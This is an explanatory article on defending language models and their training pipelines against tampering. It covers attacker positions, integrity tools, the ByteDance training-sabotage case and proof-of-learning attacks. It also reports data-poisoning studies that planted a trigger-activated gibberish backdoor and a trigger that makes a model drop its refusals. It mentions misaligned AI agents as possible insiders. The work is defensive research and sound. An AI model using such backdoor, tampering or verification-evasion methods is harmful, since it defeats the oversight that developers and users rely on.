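# Protecting neural network models and their training pipelines against tampering and unauthorised control

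## What can be changed in a model, and the tools that guard it

A neural network is a computer program that works mostly with learned numbers, called weights, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. The weights determine how the network responds to an input, and a large language model has billions of them. Changing the weights changes the model's behaviour, as does changing the data it learns from, the code that trains it or the instructions it receives while it runs. Protecting a model against tampering means deciding who may make these changes and detecting any made without permission.

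Ordinary software has the same problem, but a programmer can at least read a suspicious line of code, which nobody can do with a billion weights. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a white paper from Google, treats a model as an opaque program that people can observe on only a small fraction of its possible inputs. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) adds that malicious training data becomes part of what the model has learned and leaves no altered line for a security tool to flag. A good part of the defence therefore consists of protecting how a model is built and distributed, because inspecting the finished model may come too late.

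### Who could make a change

It helps to sort attackers by where they stand. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) takes this approach and models access positions instead of identities. Five positions cover most of what matters for a model's integrity:

- An outsider can publish things on the internet and send the model requests, and has no other access.
- A supplier provides something the developer builds on, such as a dataset, a software library or an already trained model.
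- An employee or contractor has a genuine account on the developer's systems.
- Another customer rents part of the same physical machine.
- The machine's owner, often a cloud company, controls the hardware and the software beneath the model.

One attacker can occupy several of these positions. A foreign intelligence service may poison public web pages as an outsider, or recruit an employee. Banerjee and Aarne also count misaligned AI agents among the attackers, meaning AI systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended. A coding agent with access to the training systems stands, for this purpose, where an employee stands. (Ranking attackers by budget and skill is a separate exercise.)

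Employees are probably the hardest to guard against. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading developers have admitted they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

### One model from data to answer

Suppose a company trains a language model to answer hospital pharmacists' questions about drug doses. It runs the model on rented servers and also publishes the weights so hospitals can run their own copies.

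Tampering can begin with the training data. In pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, where an outsider can plant poisoned text without touching the developer's systems. The outsider can't control whether that text gets past the developer's filters or is selected for the training run. In post-training, the developer uses a smaller, mostly private collection of example answers and human ratings. Changing that collection usually takes an employee or a data supplier, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that when a developer trains on users' feedback, outsiders can coax bad answers from the model and give them a "thumbs up".

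The training code and its settings can also be changed. The code reads the data and adjusts the weights in steps, and a setting called the learning rate controls the size of each step. Such a setting is a control signal, an input that an operator uses to direct training or a running model. Employees on the training team have access to both the code and the settings, and the supplier of a software library has indirect access to the code. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe training as often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Because restarting a long run is expensive, many training libraries also let engineers feed new data or code into a job that is already running, and a saboteur could use the same feature. The data filters are code too, so an attacker could replace a good filter with a worse one without changing the data itself.

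Training code periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and often of the training state, so that a crash does not lose the whole run. Anyone who can write to that storage can alter what training resumes from. That includes some employees, the storage's owner and, in a badly separated system, other users. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude alterations easy to catch, because zeroed weights are visible and random noise raises the model's error well above the value in the training log. They worry more about a model swap, in which the attacker replaces the real model with a poisoned one trained elsewhere. These checks may also miss an attack that Chaudhuri and colleagues mention, in which an insider overwrites a few chosen weights, because such a small edit need not change the average error at all.

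The company then uploads the finished weights to a model hub, a website where others download models. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) names three people who could alter the file at this stage: a malicious maintainer, someone who has hijacked the publishing account, and someone who intercepts the download between a mirror site and the user. The study's attacker needs to read and write the weight file but does not need the victim's private training data or the prompts that users will send. Some of the study's attacks ran on consumer hardware.

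To answer a question, a server copies the weights from disk into working memory, usually a graphics processor's. A check on the stored file cannot detect changes made to this copy. The machine's owner can access the memory, and so can another customer if the isolation between customers fails. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) warns that one small misconfiguration on a shared AI platform can give an intruder a foothold, and that an intruder with enough access could modify a model's parameters without immediate detection. It cites the security firm Wiz, which found weak isolation between customers on the Hugging Face platform. The report does not recommend private servers as a solution, since they have no inherent guarantee of security either.

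The server also places a system prompt before each pharmacist's question. This prompt contains standing instructions such as "never suggest a dose above the licensed maximum", and an employee with access to the configuration can rewrite it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, covers insiders who plant hidden instructions in a system prompt or switch off the logging that would reveal them. A system prompt is readable text, so a reviewer can check it far more easily than weights, but a single edit takes effect in every new conversation. Banerjee and Aarne note that a swapped prompt could even contain the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted earlier in the weights that appears only when the trigger is present.

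Last come the modulation parameters, numbers that scale or shift the network's internal activations while it runs. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. The main example is the steering vector, a list of numbers that pushes behaviour in a chosen direction. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer, *v* the steering vector and α its strength, the network continues its computation with

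*h′ = h + αv*

in place of *h*. The weights stay identical to the last bit, so a check on the weights passes. An employee who runs the serving software could add or replace such a vector, as could the machine's owner or the supplier of a ready-made vector. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists steering beside fine-tuning (further training on a small dataset), model editing and pruning as ways of tampering with a model. It also finds that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models say nothing about tests against tampering.

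### Integrity, confidentiality and authorisation

Security specialists distinguish several properties that people often group together when they call a model "secure". Integrity means that something has not been changed without permission. The *integrity* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collects some two dozen definitions, most of them close to this one. A few refer to changes that are unauthorised *and undetected*, which is a useful addition because several of the tools below can reveal a change but not prevent it. Confidentiality concerns who may see something. The *CIA Triad* entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) defines it as preserving authorised restrictions on access and disclosure. Authorisation is the permission itself, which NIST defines as the access privileges granted to a user, program or process.

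The pharmacy model can lose any one of these while keeping another. If a thief copies the weights and leaves the originals alone, the company loses confidentiality, but the model that answers pharmacists keeps its integrity. The thief could still alter the copy. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) observes, many safeguards reside in the weights, so whoever holds a copy could strip them out. If another customer on the server corrupts a few weights in memory without being able to read them, the model loses integrity but the weights stay secret. If an engineer with permission to install test models uses her own password to install one for the hospitals, her login is genuine but she has exceeded her authorisation.

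The definition of integrity depends on authorisation, so a company that has never written down who may change the system prompt, and who must approve the change, will struggle to tell whether a given edit was tampering.

Encryption mostly protects confidentiality. Suppose the company encrypts its weight file, and an engineer who maintains the model has access to the key. She can decrypt the file, change some numbers, encrypt the result and save it under the old name. The server will decrypt the new file as usual. Some forms of encryption also detect changes made by people without the key, but her file passes that check because she has the key. To stop her, the company must require more than one person's access to change the file, or compare the file with a reference that she cannot rewrite.

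### What each tool proves

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Google's internal catalogue records one for each model and dataset using SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, but not that the original was sound or who made it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly comparing the hash of the model on the servers with a reference hash. An attacker who can replace both the file and the reference hash can defeat this check. The check is much harder during training because the weights keep changing, so there is no stable reference.

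To sign a file digitally, the signer uses a secret key to compute a value from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. A valid signature proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this file, but not that this person was entitled to use the key or that the file is harmless. Chaudhuri and colleagues distinguish the publisher who uploads a model from the trainer who produced it. The publisher's signature gives no protection against changes made before the publisher signed. Large models need a signing format that covers many files at once.

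Provenance is a record of where an artifact came from and what was done to it, including the data, code and machines used. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a system that generates such records for training runs, with hashes that let users check models and outputs against the record. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider provenance useful for security only if a trusted system creates it at the time of the build and any later changes to it can be detected. Even then, an accurate record does not fix a poisoned dataset, but once the poisoning is discovered, the company can look up which models were trained on the bad data.

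An attestation is a signed statement about what someone ran or built. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks such statements before a model enters a trusted environment, then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. Each statement includes the model's hash, so nobody can attach it to a different model, but the signer can still sign a false statement. Tan and colleagues also concede that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor, since a model can arrive exactly as its maker built it and still contain one. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement about its own state, following a set protocol with whoever requests it.

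A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's own software. Ordinary encryption protects files on disk, but the data must normally be decrypted before the processor can use it. A trusted execution environment protects the data during that use. Combined with remote attestation, it also gives a remote customer evidence that the expected code is running inside it. It does not protect against weights that someone altered before loading them. Researchers have also breached several such environments, and AI Security Priorities describes the technology as insufficient for highly sensitive national security settings.

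Two-person approval requires two authorised people for one sensitive action. NIST's *dual authorization* entry also requires each of them to be capable of detecting an incorrect step. Google applies the principle to the code on its production systems, where no single person can make an unapproved change. Approval doesn't prove that the two people understood what they approved. They can hardly judge a model's weights by looking at them, so the second person needs a hash, a provenance record and test results to compare. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* recommends considering a rotation of the duty to make collusion harder, and warns of the delay when safety demands an immediate response. Another gap is that senior executives can often override security controls, as Banerjee and Aarne note.

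### How to tell whether a defence works

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. If an attacker tries 200 times to make the pharmacy model recommend an overdose and succeeds 150 times, the rate is 75%. A defence that lowers the rate to 5% may be good enough if the attacker gets only a few attempts. With 20 independent attempts at 5% each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

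The number of false alarms, meaning harmless items that a defence flags as attacks, matters most when attacks are rare. A filter that screens a billion documents, 500 of them malicious, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones would discard about a million good documents. Even if it caught all 500 malicious ones, only about one in 2,000 flagged documents would be malicious. Catching nearly all malicious documents may also not be enough. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker on a very large model would need to poison only about 0.00029% of the training data.

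The time, computing power, storage and staff hours that a defence requires often determine whether anyone switches it on. For instance, Google's signing library can sign every checkpoint of a training run, but in 2024 it did not do so by default, because checkpoints are huge and signing them can slow the work. Tan and colleagues plan to measure the delay their gate adds for each model and how often it quarantines harmless models, since a person has to deal with each one quarantined.

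All these figures depend on what the attacker knew. A fixed attack uses the same method whatever the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs around it. A filter that searches training data for a known trigger phrase may score perfectly against a fixed attack that uses the phrase, but fail completely once the attacker has read the filter's code and chosen another phrase. An insider is well placed to do this. Tan and colleagues state that they do not claim completeness against adaptive attackers. A low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who has studied it.

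## Sabotage of training at ByteDance, and records that can expose it

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with his own team's training jobs. He had a genuine account on the company's systems, so he didn't need to break into anything. People on both sides have since described what happened, but they agree on little.

### What ByteDance confirmed and what remains in dispute

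In October 2024, after rumours had spread on Chinese social media, ByteDance confirmed that the intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. In the same statement, quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, it denied any effect on formal commercial projects, the online business or the company's large models. In a later notice, reported by 廖 (2024) in *字節跳動提告前實習生「竄改代碼」！索賠3638萬元並公開道歉*, the company dated the interference to June and July 2024 and attributed it to the intern's unhappiness with how the team shared out its resources.

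Fortune (2024) described anonymous posts claiming that a trainee had injected code and altered parameters on a group of GPU machines, causing up to $10 million in damage. Other posts said he attended meetings about the problem while "pretending to be clueless". *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026) reports that ByteDance called the damage figure seriously exaggerated, along with a claim, also from anonymous posts, that 8,000 GPUs were affected.

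Fuller accounts appeared in October 2026, when the former intern gave a podcast interview and former colleagues circulated a written reply. *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), by the Chinese technology news desk 凤凰网科技, compares the two. He says he acted about five times in roughly ten days, using a program that GPT wrote for him to stall or stop another intern's jobs. He says he was angry that this intern kept stopping other people's work. The colleagues describe four months of disruption to two projects: LlamaGen, an image-generation project using no more than 100 GPUs, and then Goku, a much larger video-generation project. They also say that he joined the meetings in which the team tried to find the fault, so named people now support this part of the 2024 rumours.

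Three people signed the colleagues' document, and 凤凰网科技 confirmed from public profiles that two of them were joint first authors on Goku. The document is therefore much better evidence than the 2024 posts, but its signatories are also the people whose work suffered, and no outside investigator has published the underlying logs. Neither ByteDance nor the former intern had responded to the document's new claims when the article appeared.

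ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing in November 2024. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* lists its demands as 8 million yuan in compensation, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The company had at first left discipline to his university, and 廖 reports that it sued after he repeatedly denied responsibility and blamed another intern. The court of first instance found a breach of contract and awarded 500,000 yuan, but rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

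Some reports say he also lost all his wages. One is IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, which relays a Bloomberg account. He himself describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to three years of wages plus some of the company's legal costs, so the lost wages may already be included in that sum.

### Why sabotage looks like bad luck

According to the colleagues' document, between May and July 2024 the Goku team read logs, restarted jobs and tried to reproduce the faults on other machines. The faults came and went, so when a run recovered after some change, nobody could tell whether the change had fixed it. When only a few machines in a large group misbehave, the cause could be the hardware, the data, the settings or the training code.

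Accidental failures are common enough to hide much interference. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, and attributes roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. At the same rate per GPU, training on a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would be interrupted about once every two days. The former intern admits to interfering about as often, roughly five times in ten days.

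Some changes are harder to notice than a stopped job, because the job keeps running and only the result gets worse. For example, suppose a model has a single weight *w*, whose best value is 0 and whose error is ½*w*². Each training step multiplies *w* by (1 − η), where η is the learning rate. Starting from *w* = 1 with η = 0.1, the weight falls to 0.12 after 20 steps. If someone halves the learning rate to 0.05, it falls only to 0.36, and the error is nearly nine times as large. But the error still falls at every step and the program reports no fault, so an engineer looking at the curve might conclude that the model was a poor idea.

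A saboteur can hide tampering in gradients in a similar way. A gradient is the list of numbers used to calculate how to adjust each weight, and large training jobs average the gradients from many machines. If 64 machines compute the same gradient but one reverses its sign, the average shrinks by about 3%, which nobody would notice on a chart.

Training data is deliberately put in random order, so an unusual order is hard to notice. In a job spread over eight machines, each machine should read a different eighth of the data. If a fault in the sampling code gives all eight the same portion, the model learns from only an eighth of the data, while the logs show the usual number of examples processed. Programmers also make this mistake by accident, so a saboteur could plausibly claim to have done the same.

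The Goku team found the cause by luck, according to the document. On 30 July 2024, while investigating another faulty run, members noticed strange edits on one machine to PyTorch, the software library that ran their training. The edits affected the DataLoader, which feeds examples to the model. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and the intern had used it. The next day, the team found files related to data sampling and gradient handling in the intern's personal directory.

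A mismatch between the library on the machine and the one that should have been there revealed the tampering, which the loss curves hadn't shown in three months. A team can check for such mismatches if it has recorded what should be installed.

### Keeping unauthorised changes out of a training job

Least privilege means giving each person only the access that their work requires. A criminal case at another, unnamed Beijing company shows the danger of announcing this rule without enforcing it. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that the company moved one department's data to a new cluster and told its staff that they no longer had permission to use the old one, which they all acknowledged. In September 2024 an engineer from that department logged in to the old cluster with his password, which still worked, and started deleting another department's folder. He then went home, and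 the deletion ran for more than 17 hours, affecting about 89 terabytes of models and training data. Closing the old accounts on the day of the move would have stopped him. A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and his appeal failed in June 2026.

ByteDance may have had a similar weakness. According to 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), the former intern said in the interview that the colleague he targeted had administrator rights and could therefore stop other people's jobs more openly. If he is right, an intern could stop colleagues' experiments on a shared cluster, a power few interns would need.

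Isolation limits what a person with a genuine account can reach. Each job runs in its own container, a packaged environment with its own copy of the libraries, which only the job's owner can enter. The container should start from a read-only image with a known hash, so that an edit made on one machine disappears at the next launch. Researchers debug by logging in to each other's machines, so stricter isolation makes it harder for them to help colleagues.

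Two-person code review would have missed the altered DataLoader, because reviewers see only changes submitted to the shared repository and the DataLoader was in a library installed on one machine. Review therefore needs to be paired with a check at launch that hashes the whole environment and blocks the run unless the environment matches the approved version. Settings also need review, because a new learning rate typed into the launch command may change the run more than a hundred lines of code would, and no reviewer sees it.

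A signed configuration closes that gap. The team writes the settings into one file, two people approve and sign it, and the launch system checks the signatures before it starts the job. Tan and colleagues, whose proposed gate checks models before admission, give a useful list of what such a record should contain:

- the exact versions of the datasets, and how training samples from them
- the training scripts and the container image
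- the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the random seeds
- the accelerator type and driver versions
- start and end times, with hashes of the logs and of the resulting model

When a curve is ambiguous, the team can use such a file to check whether the training settings were changed. Suppose the approved schedule lowers the learning rate in a straight line from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps. At step 40,000 it should be 0.00018. If the log shows 0.00009, the team knows within a minute that somebody or something has changed it.

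Engineers often have good reasons to change settings in the middle of a long run, and each change needs a fresh approval, so a busy team will be tempted to let one person hold both keys. The log can also be wrong. Someone who edits the optimiser's code could apply one learning rate and record another, and somebody would have to repeat the calculation to catch it.

Attackers can also tamper with training through checkpoint files. PyTorch traditionally saves checkpoints in a Python format called pickle, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Anyone able to write to checkpoint storage could then run code inside the training job, with all of the job's permissions. Formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a short description of their layout. Tan and colleagues propose banning unsafe formats at the point of entry and quarantining a file until someone repackages it.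 Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default refused to run arbitrary code from a checkpoint. However, a safe format doesn't prevent someone from altering the weights, and altered weights load normally.

### Recording a training run with Atlas

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system built at Intel Labs that creates provenance records while a model is being made. Its design allows for dishonesty by the company running the training machines, the model hub and even the model's producer, but it requires trust in the people who check the records and the service that stores them.

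A program called the attestation client runs alongside the training job and hashes all its inputs, such as datasets, starting weights and code, and all its outputs. It also tracks what happens during training, including changes to the weights, settings and configuration.

The training job runs inside a trusted execution environment, a shielded part of the processor. Before training starts, the client measures the hardware, firmware and software and checks them against the expected values. When a stage finishes, it combines all the measurements into one record and signs it with a key generated by the trusted hardware. Editing the record would break the signature, so a dishonest machine owner would have to defeat the hardware to forge it.

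Each record also contains the hashes of the records for its inputs. The record for a finished model points to the record for its fine-tuning run, which points to the records for the dataset and the base model. If someone replaces an early record, its hash changes and no longer matches the hash stored in the records that point to it.

The records then go into a transparency log, which accepts new entries but no edits. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the top hash, remains. Changing any old entry changes the top hash, so an outsider who saved last month's top hash can detect the edit. The log also holds the "golden values", the known good hashes that a verifier compares each artifact against.

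A verifier checks the signatures and golden values, then checks that the recorded operations ran as expected, then follows the chain back as far as its own policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tried the prototype on two fine-tuning jobs, one for the language model BERT and one for a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results. Training took less than 8% longer in all their tests, mostly because of the time spent generating records. Checking time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut it by up to half. They call these measurements preliminary. They evaluated security by reasoning through each threat and did not attempt any attacks, so they have not measured the prototype's detection rate.

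Large models also train mainly on GPUs, and the paper acknowledges that supporting attestation for GPUs and other accelerators is still difficult. The prototype's hardware protection came from Intel's TDX, which shields virtual machines on the main processor. The eight per cent overhead on a small fine-tuning job is therefore a weak guide to the overhead of the same guarantees on thousands of GPUs.

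Atlas would have helped at ByteDance if a hash of the approved PyTorch library had been stored out of the saboteur's reach. Checking the library against that hash would have exposed the altered DataLoader at the next launch. The shielded environment would have helped less, because it keeps out the machine's owner and other outsiders, but not a team member with a valid login to the job.

The colleagues' document contains another allegation that this kind of record is better suited to test. It claims that the intern submitted PixArt, an openly available image generator, for internal testing as the result of his own large training project. It adds that the system inserted the word "City" into every prompt so that colleagues comparing outputs would not notice. The intern has not responded to the claim, and no court has examined it. With a chain of records, colleagues could, instead of comparing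 pictures, check whether the deployed file's hash led back to the training run.

### Checking a run by repeating parts of it

Atlas records which code ran and relies on hardware to authenticate the record. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) instead rely on repeating training steps. They designed their scheme for ownership disputes, in which a company must show that it trained a model and didn't steal it, and for checking outside contractors' work.

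The trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. Write *W*ₜ for the weights at step *t*. The trainer also records which examples it used between checkpoints, in which order, and with which settings. A verifier loads *W*ₜ, repeats the next *k* steps with the recorded data and settings, and obtains its own result, *W*′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

distance(*W*′ₜ₊ₖ, *W*ₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where δ is the largest difference it will tolerate. The distance combines the differences across all the weights into one number.

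A model with one weight, *w*, is enough to show the arithmetic. It predicts *wx*, its error is ½(*wx* − *y*)², and the gradient is (*wx* − *y*)*x*. The recorded learning rate is 0.1, the stored checkpoint is *W*ₜ = 1, and the next two examples are (*x* = 1, *y* = 2) and (*x* = 2, *y* = 5).

1. For the first example, the gradient is (1 − 2) × 1 = −1. The new weight is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.
2. For the second, it is (2.2 − 5) × 2 = −5.6. The new weight is 1.1 + 0.56 = 1.66.

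So the verifier gets *W*′ₜ₊₂ = 1.66. Let δ be 0.001. An honest trainer whose machine rounded slightly differently might have stored 1.6602, which the verifier accepts because the difference is only 0.0002. If someone secretly halved the learning rate, the stored weight would be 1.34, which the verifier rejects because the difference is 0.32.

Setting δ to zero would make the scheme much stronger, but the verifier would then reject honest trainers too. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions affects the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real processors keep more digits, but GPUs split large sums among thousands of small processing units, and different GPU models split them differently. The resulting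 rounding differences can grow over *k* steps, so the verifier has to set δ above the largest difference it expects between honest machines.

A cheat can use the same allowance. With a learning rate of 0.0999 in the example, the stored weight would be about 1.6594. The difference is 0.0006, and the verifier accepts it. One such change is harmless, but the verifier starts every check from the trainer's own stored checkpoint, so the deviations don't count against each other. Over 1,000 segments, a push of 0.001 each time in the same direction could add up to 1, which is as large as the weight was at the start. (Ordinary training would pull against the push, so this is an upper limit.)

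The records are also large. To repeat a step exactly, a verifier usually needs the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights. At 12 bytes per weight, one checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes 84 gigabytes, and 1,000 of them take 84 terabytes.

### How researchers broke proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that faking a proof would take at least as much work as training the model honestly. About a year later, in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) found an attack that takes considerably less. To invent a training history, a thief who has the final weights makes up intermediate checkpoints, then adjusts training examples until a step from one invented checkpoint lands close enough to the next.

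In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023), Fang, Jia and colleagues, a group that included the scheme's original designers, showed that the earlier attacks were hard to reproduce or could be defeated by changing the verifier's settings. They then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. One relies on very small updates. In the one-weight example, a thief with a stolen weight of 2 could start at 1 and claim a learning rate of almost zero. Each replay then returns nearly the same weight it started from, so the next invented checkpoint can be 0.0009 higher without exceeding δ. After about 1,100 segments, the fake history reaches 2, and the verifier has accepted every segment.

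Another attack exploited the way the verifier chose which segments of training to repeat. Repeating all of them would take as much computation as the training itself, so the original scheme checked only the largest updates in each pass through the data. A cheat could fabricate all but a few large updates, which the verifier would then check and find genuine. Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how deep networks learn.

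These attacks are less of a threat to a company worried about sabotage, because they assume that the cheat writes the whole record, and a saboteur inside an honest company may control only one machine or one library. If the company stores the records where he can't edit them and repeats segments of training on a clean machine, the results should differ from the record if he altered the DataLoader. The Goku team reran jobs on other machines to see whether they failed again, which is a different test from comparing their weights with a stored value.

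Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, fixed part of the scheme. They had the trainer commit to the random seed in advance, which leaves less freedom to fabricate a training history. A model also does unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen, so they used this to test whether the model had just trained on the claimed data when a checkpoint was saved. Their checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but those attacks all predated the checks.

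### Verifiable training in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly tried to get rid of δ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) has the trainer calculate with more digits than the final result needs, round at fixed points, and pass the auditor its rounding decisions in doubtful cases. The auditor can then reproduce the training exactly on a different type of GPU. The method worked across three types of Nvidia GPU for ResNet-50 (an image model with 23 million weights) and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

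Disputes about a training run take little computation to settle if the run can be repeated exactly. The trainer and the auditor each keep hashes of their checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, they compare the middle ones, then the middle of whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons find the segment where the two runs first diverge, and a referee needs to repeat only that segment. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for clients who hire several computing providers. The client gets the correct result if at least one provider is honest. The accompanying software library fixes the order of additions so that different machines produce identical bits, which slows the computation somewhat.

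Cryptographic proofs would remove the need for repetition. The trainer produces a proof that it followed the training procedure, and anybody can check it quickly without seeing the data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a method in which the check takes 130 milliseconds. Producing the proof took about 15 minutes for each training step on a network with 10 million weights, so proving a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years. This is probably the strongest guarantee available, but at that speed it can't be used for large models.

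The more practical projects of 2025 and 2026, including Atlas and AIBoMGen, the record generator for training runs, use signed records. Tan and colleagues have so far published only a plan for testing their gate against a planted software package, malicious files collected from a model hub, and models with backdoors. These systems cost less than repeating the training, but they show only that an approved process ran, not that its arithmetic was correct. None of the demonstrations described here covered the training of a frontier model.

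A developer checking its own training runs has an easier problem than two parties who distrust each other. It can choose segments at random and repeat them on the same type of GPU with the same software, where deterministic settings can often make the results match bit for bit. Suppose sabotage affects 10% of a run's 1,000 segments. Repeating 30 of them takes about 3% of the original computation and has roughly a 96% chance of including at least one bad segment (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the saboteur altered only five segments, the chance falls to about 14%, so these checks will usually miss a short intervention. They will also usually miss anything the company approved by mistake, such as harmful examples in the dataset, because the repeated segments train on the same data.

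## Hidden behaviour planted through training data

Poisoned data can plant a backdoor even when nobody has tampered with the training run itself, because the model learns to predict whatever text the dataset contains. If the same kind of text always follows one rare phrase, the model learns to produce that kind of text after the phrase. Because the phrase seldom appears otherwise, the rest of the model's behaviour changes little.

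In the pharmacy example, an outsider might publish web pages in which a made-up product code always comes before a dose ten times too high. The finished model would pass the company's tests and answer pharmacists correctly until a question contained the code. How realistic this attack is depends largely on how many such pages it requires.

### The 250-document experiment

Earlier studies of poisoned pre-training mostly assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), that means planting 260 million tokens, and the amount grows with the size of the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. The UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing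 Institute and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the study jointly.

The team trained language models from scratch in four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. Because the larger models also got more text, the team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount. It trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, 72 in total.

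The trigger was the word SUDO in angle brackets. Each poisoned document consisted of a piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. A model that learned this pattern would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is high when the text is hard to predict. For a text of *n* tokens,

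*perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ)*

where *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*th token given the ones before it. If every token had a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. The team had each model continue 300 clean passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. A rise of more than 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, where perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

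"Near-constant" is accurate because the four model sizes did not behave identically. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. In Anthropic's published charts, its final rise was about 240 after 250 documents, compared with roughly 400 to 500 for the larger three. With 500 documents, all four finished close together.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn something, which would offset the extra clean text. This does not fully explain the runs on half and double the data, where the model's size stayed the same and gibberish still set in after about the same number of poisoned documents. Dilution therefore seems to matter little even without a larger model to offset it.

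The team repeated the test with a second behaviour, switching from English to German. To use less compute, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on. Putting many of them in one training step made the attack less efficient. The team guesses that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned text.

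The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, with a more worrying behaviour. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The result also held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

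### What the experiment leaves open

Gibberish is a nuisance, but it is easy to notice. Anthropic points out that earlier researchers found it harder to plant subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code or dropping safety rules. The study tested planting the dropping of safety rules during fine-tuning, but not during pre-training. Its largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models, and the trend found across a twentyfold range of sizes may or may not continue in larger models.

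The pre-trained models also never went through safety training, as every commercial chatbot does. Souly and colleagues call the earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive such training inconclusive. One group found that gibberish backdoors survived two kinds of post-training, but its larger models had trained on less text than is usual for their size. Another found that backdoors persist better in larger models, but it had planted them after pre-training.

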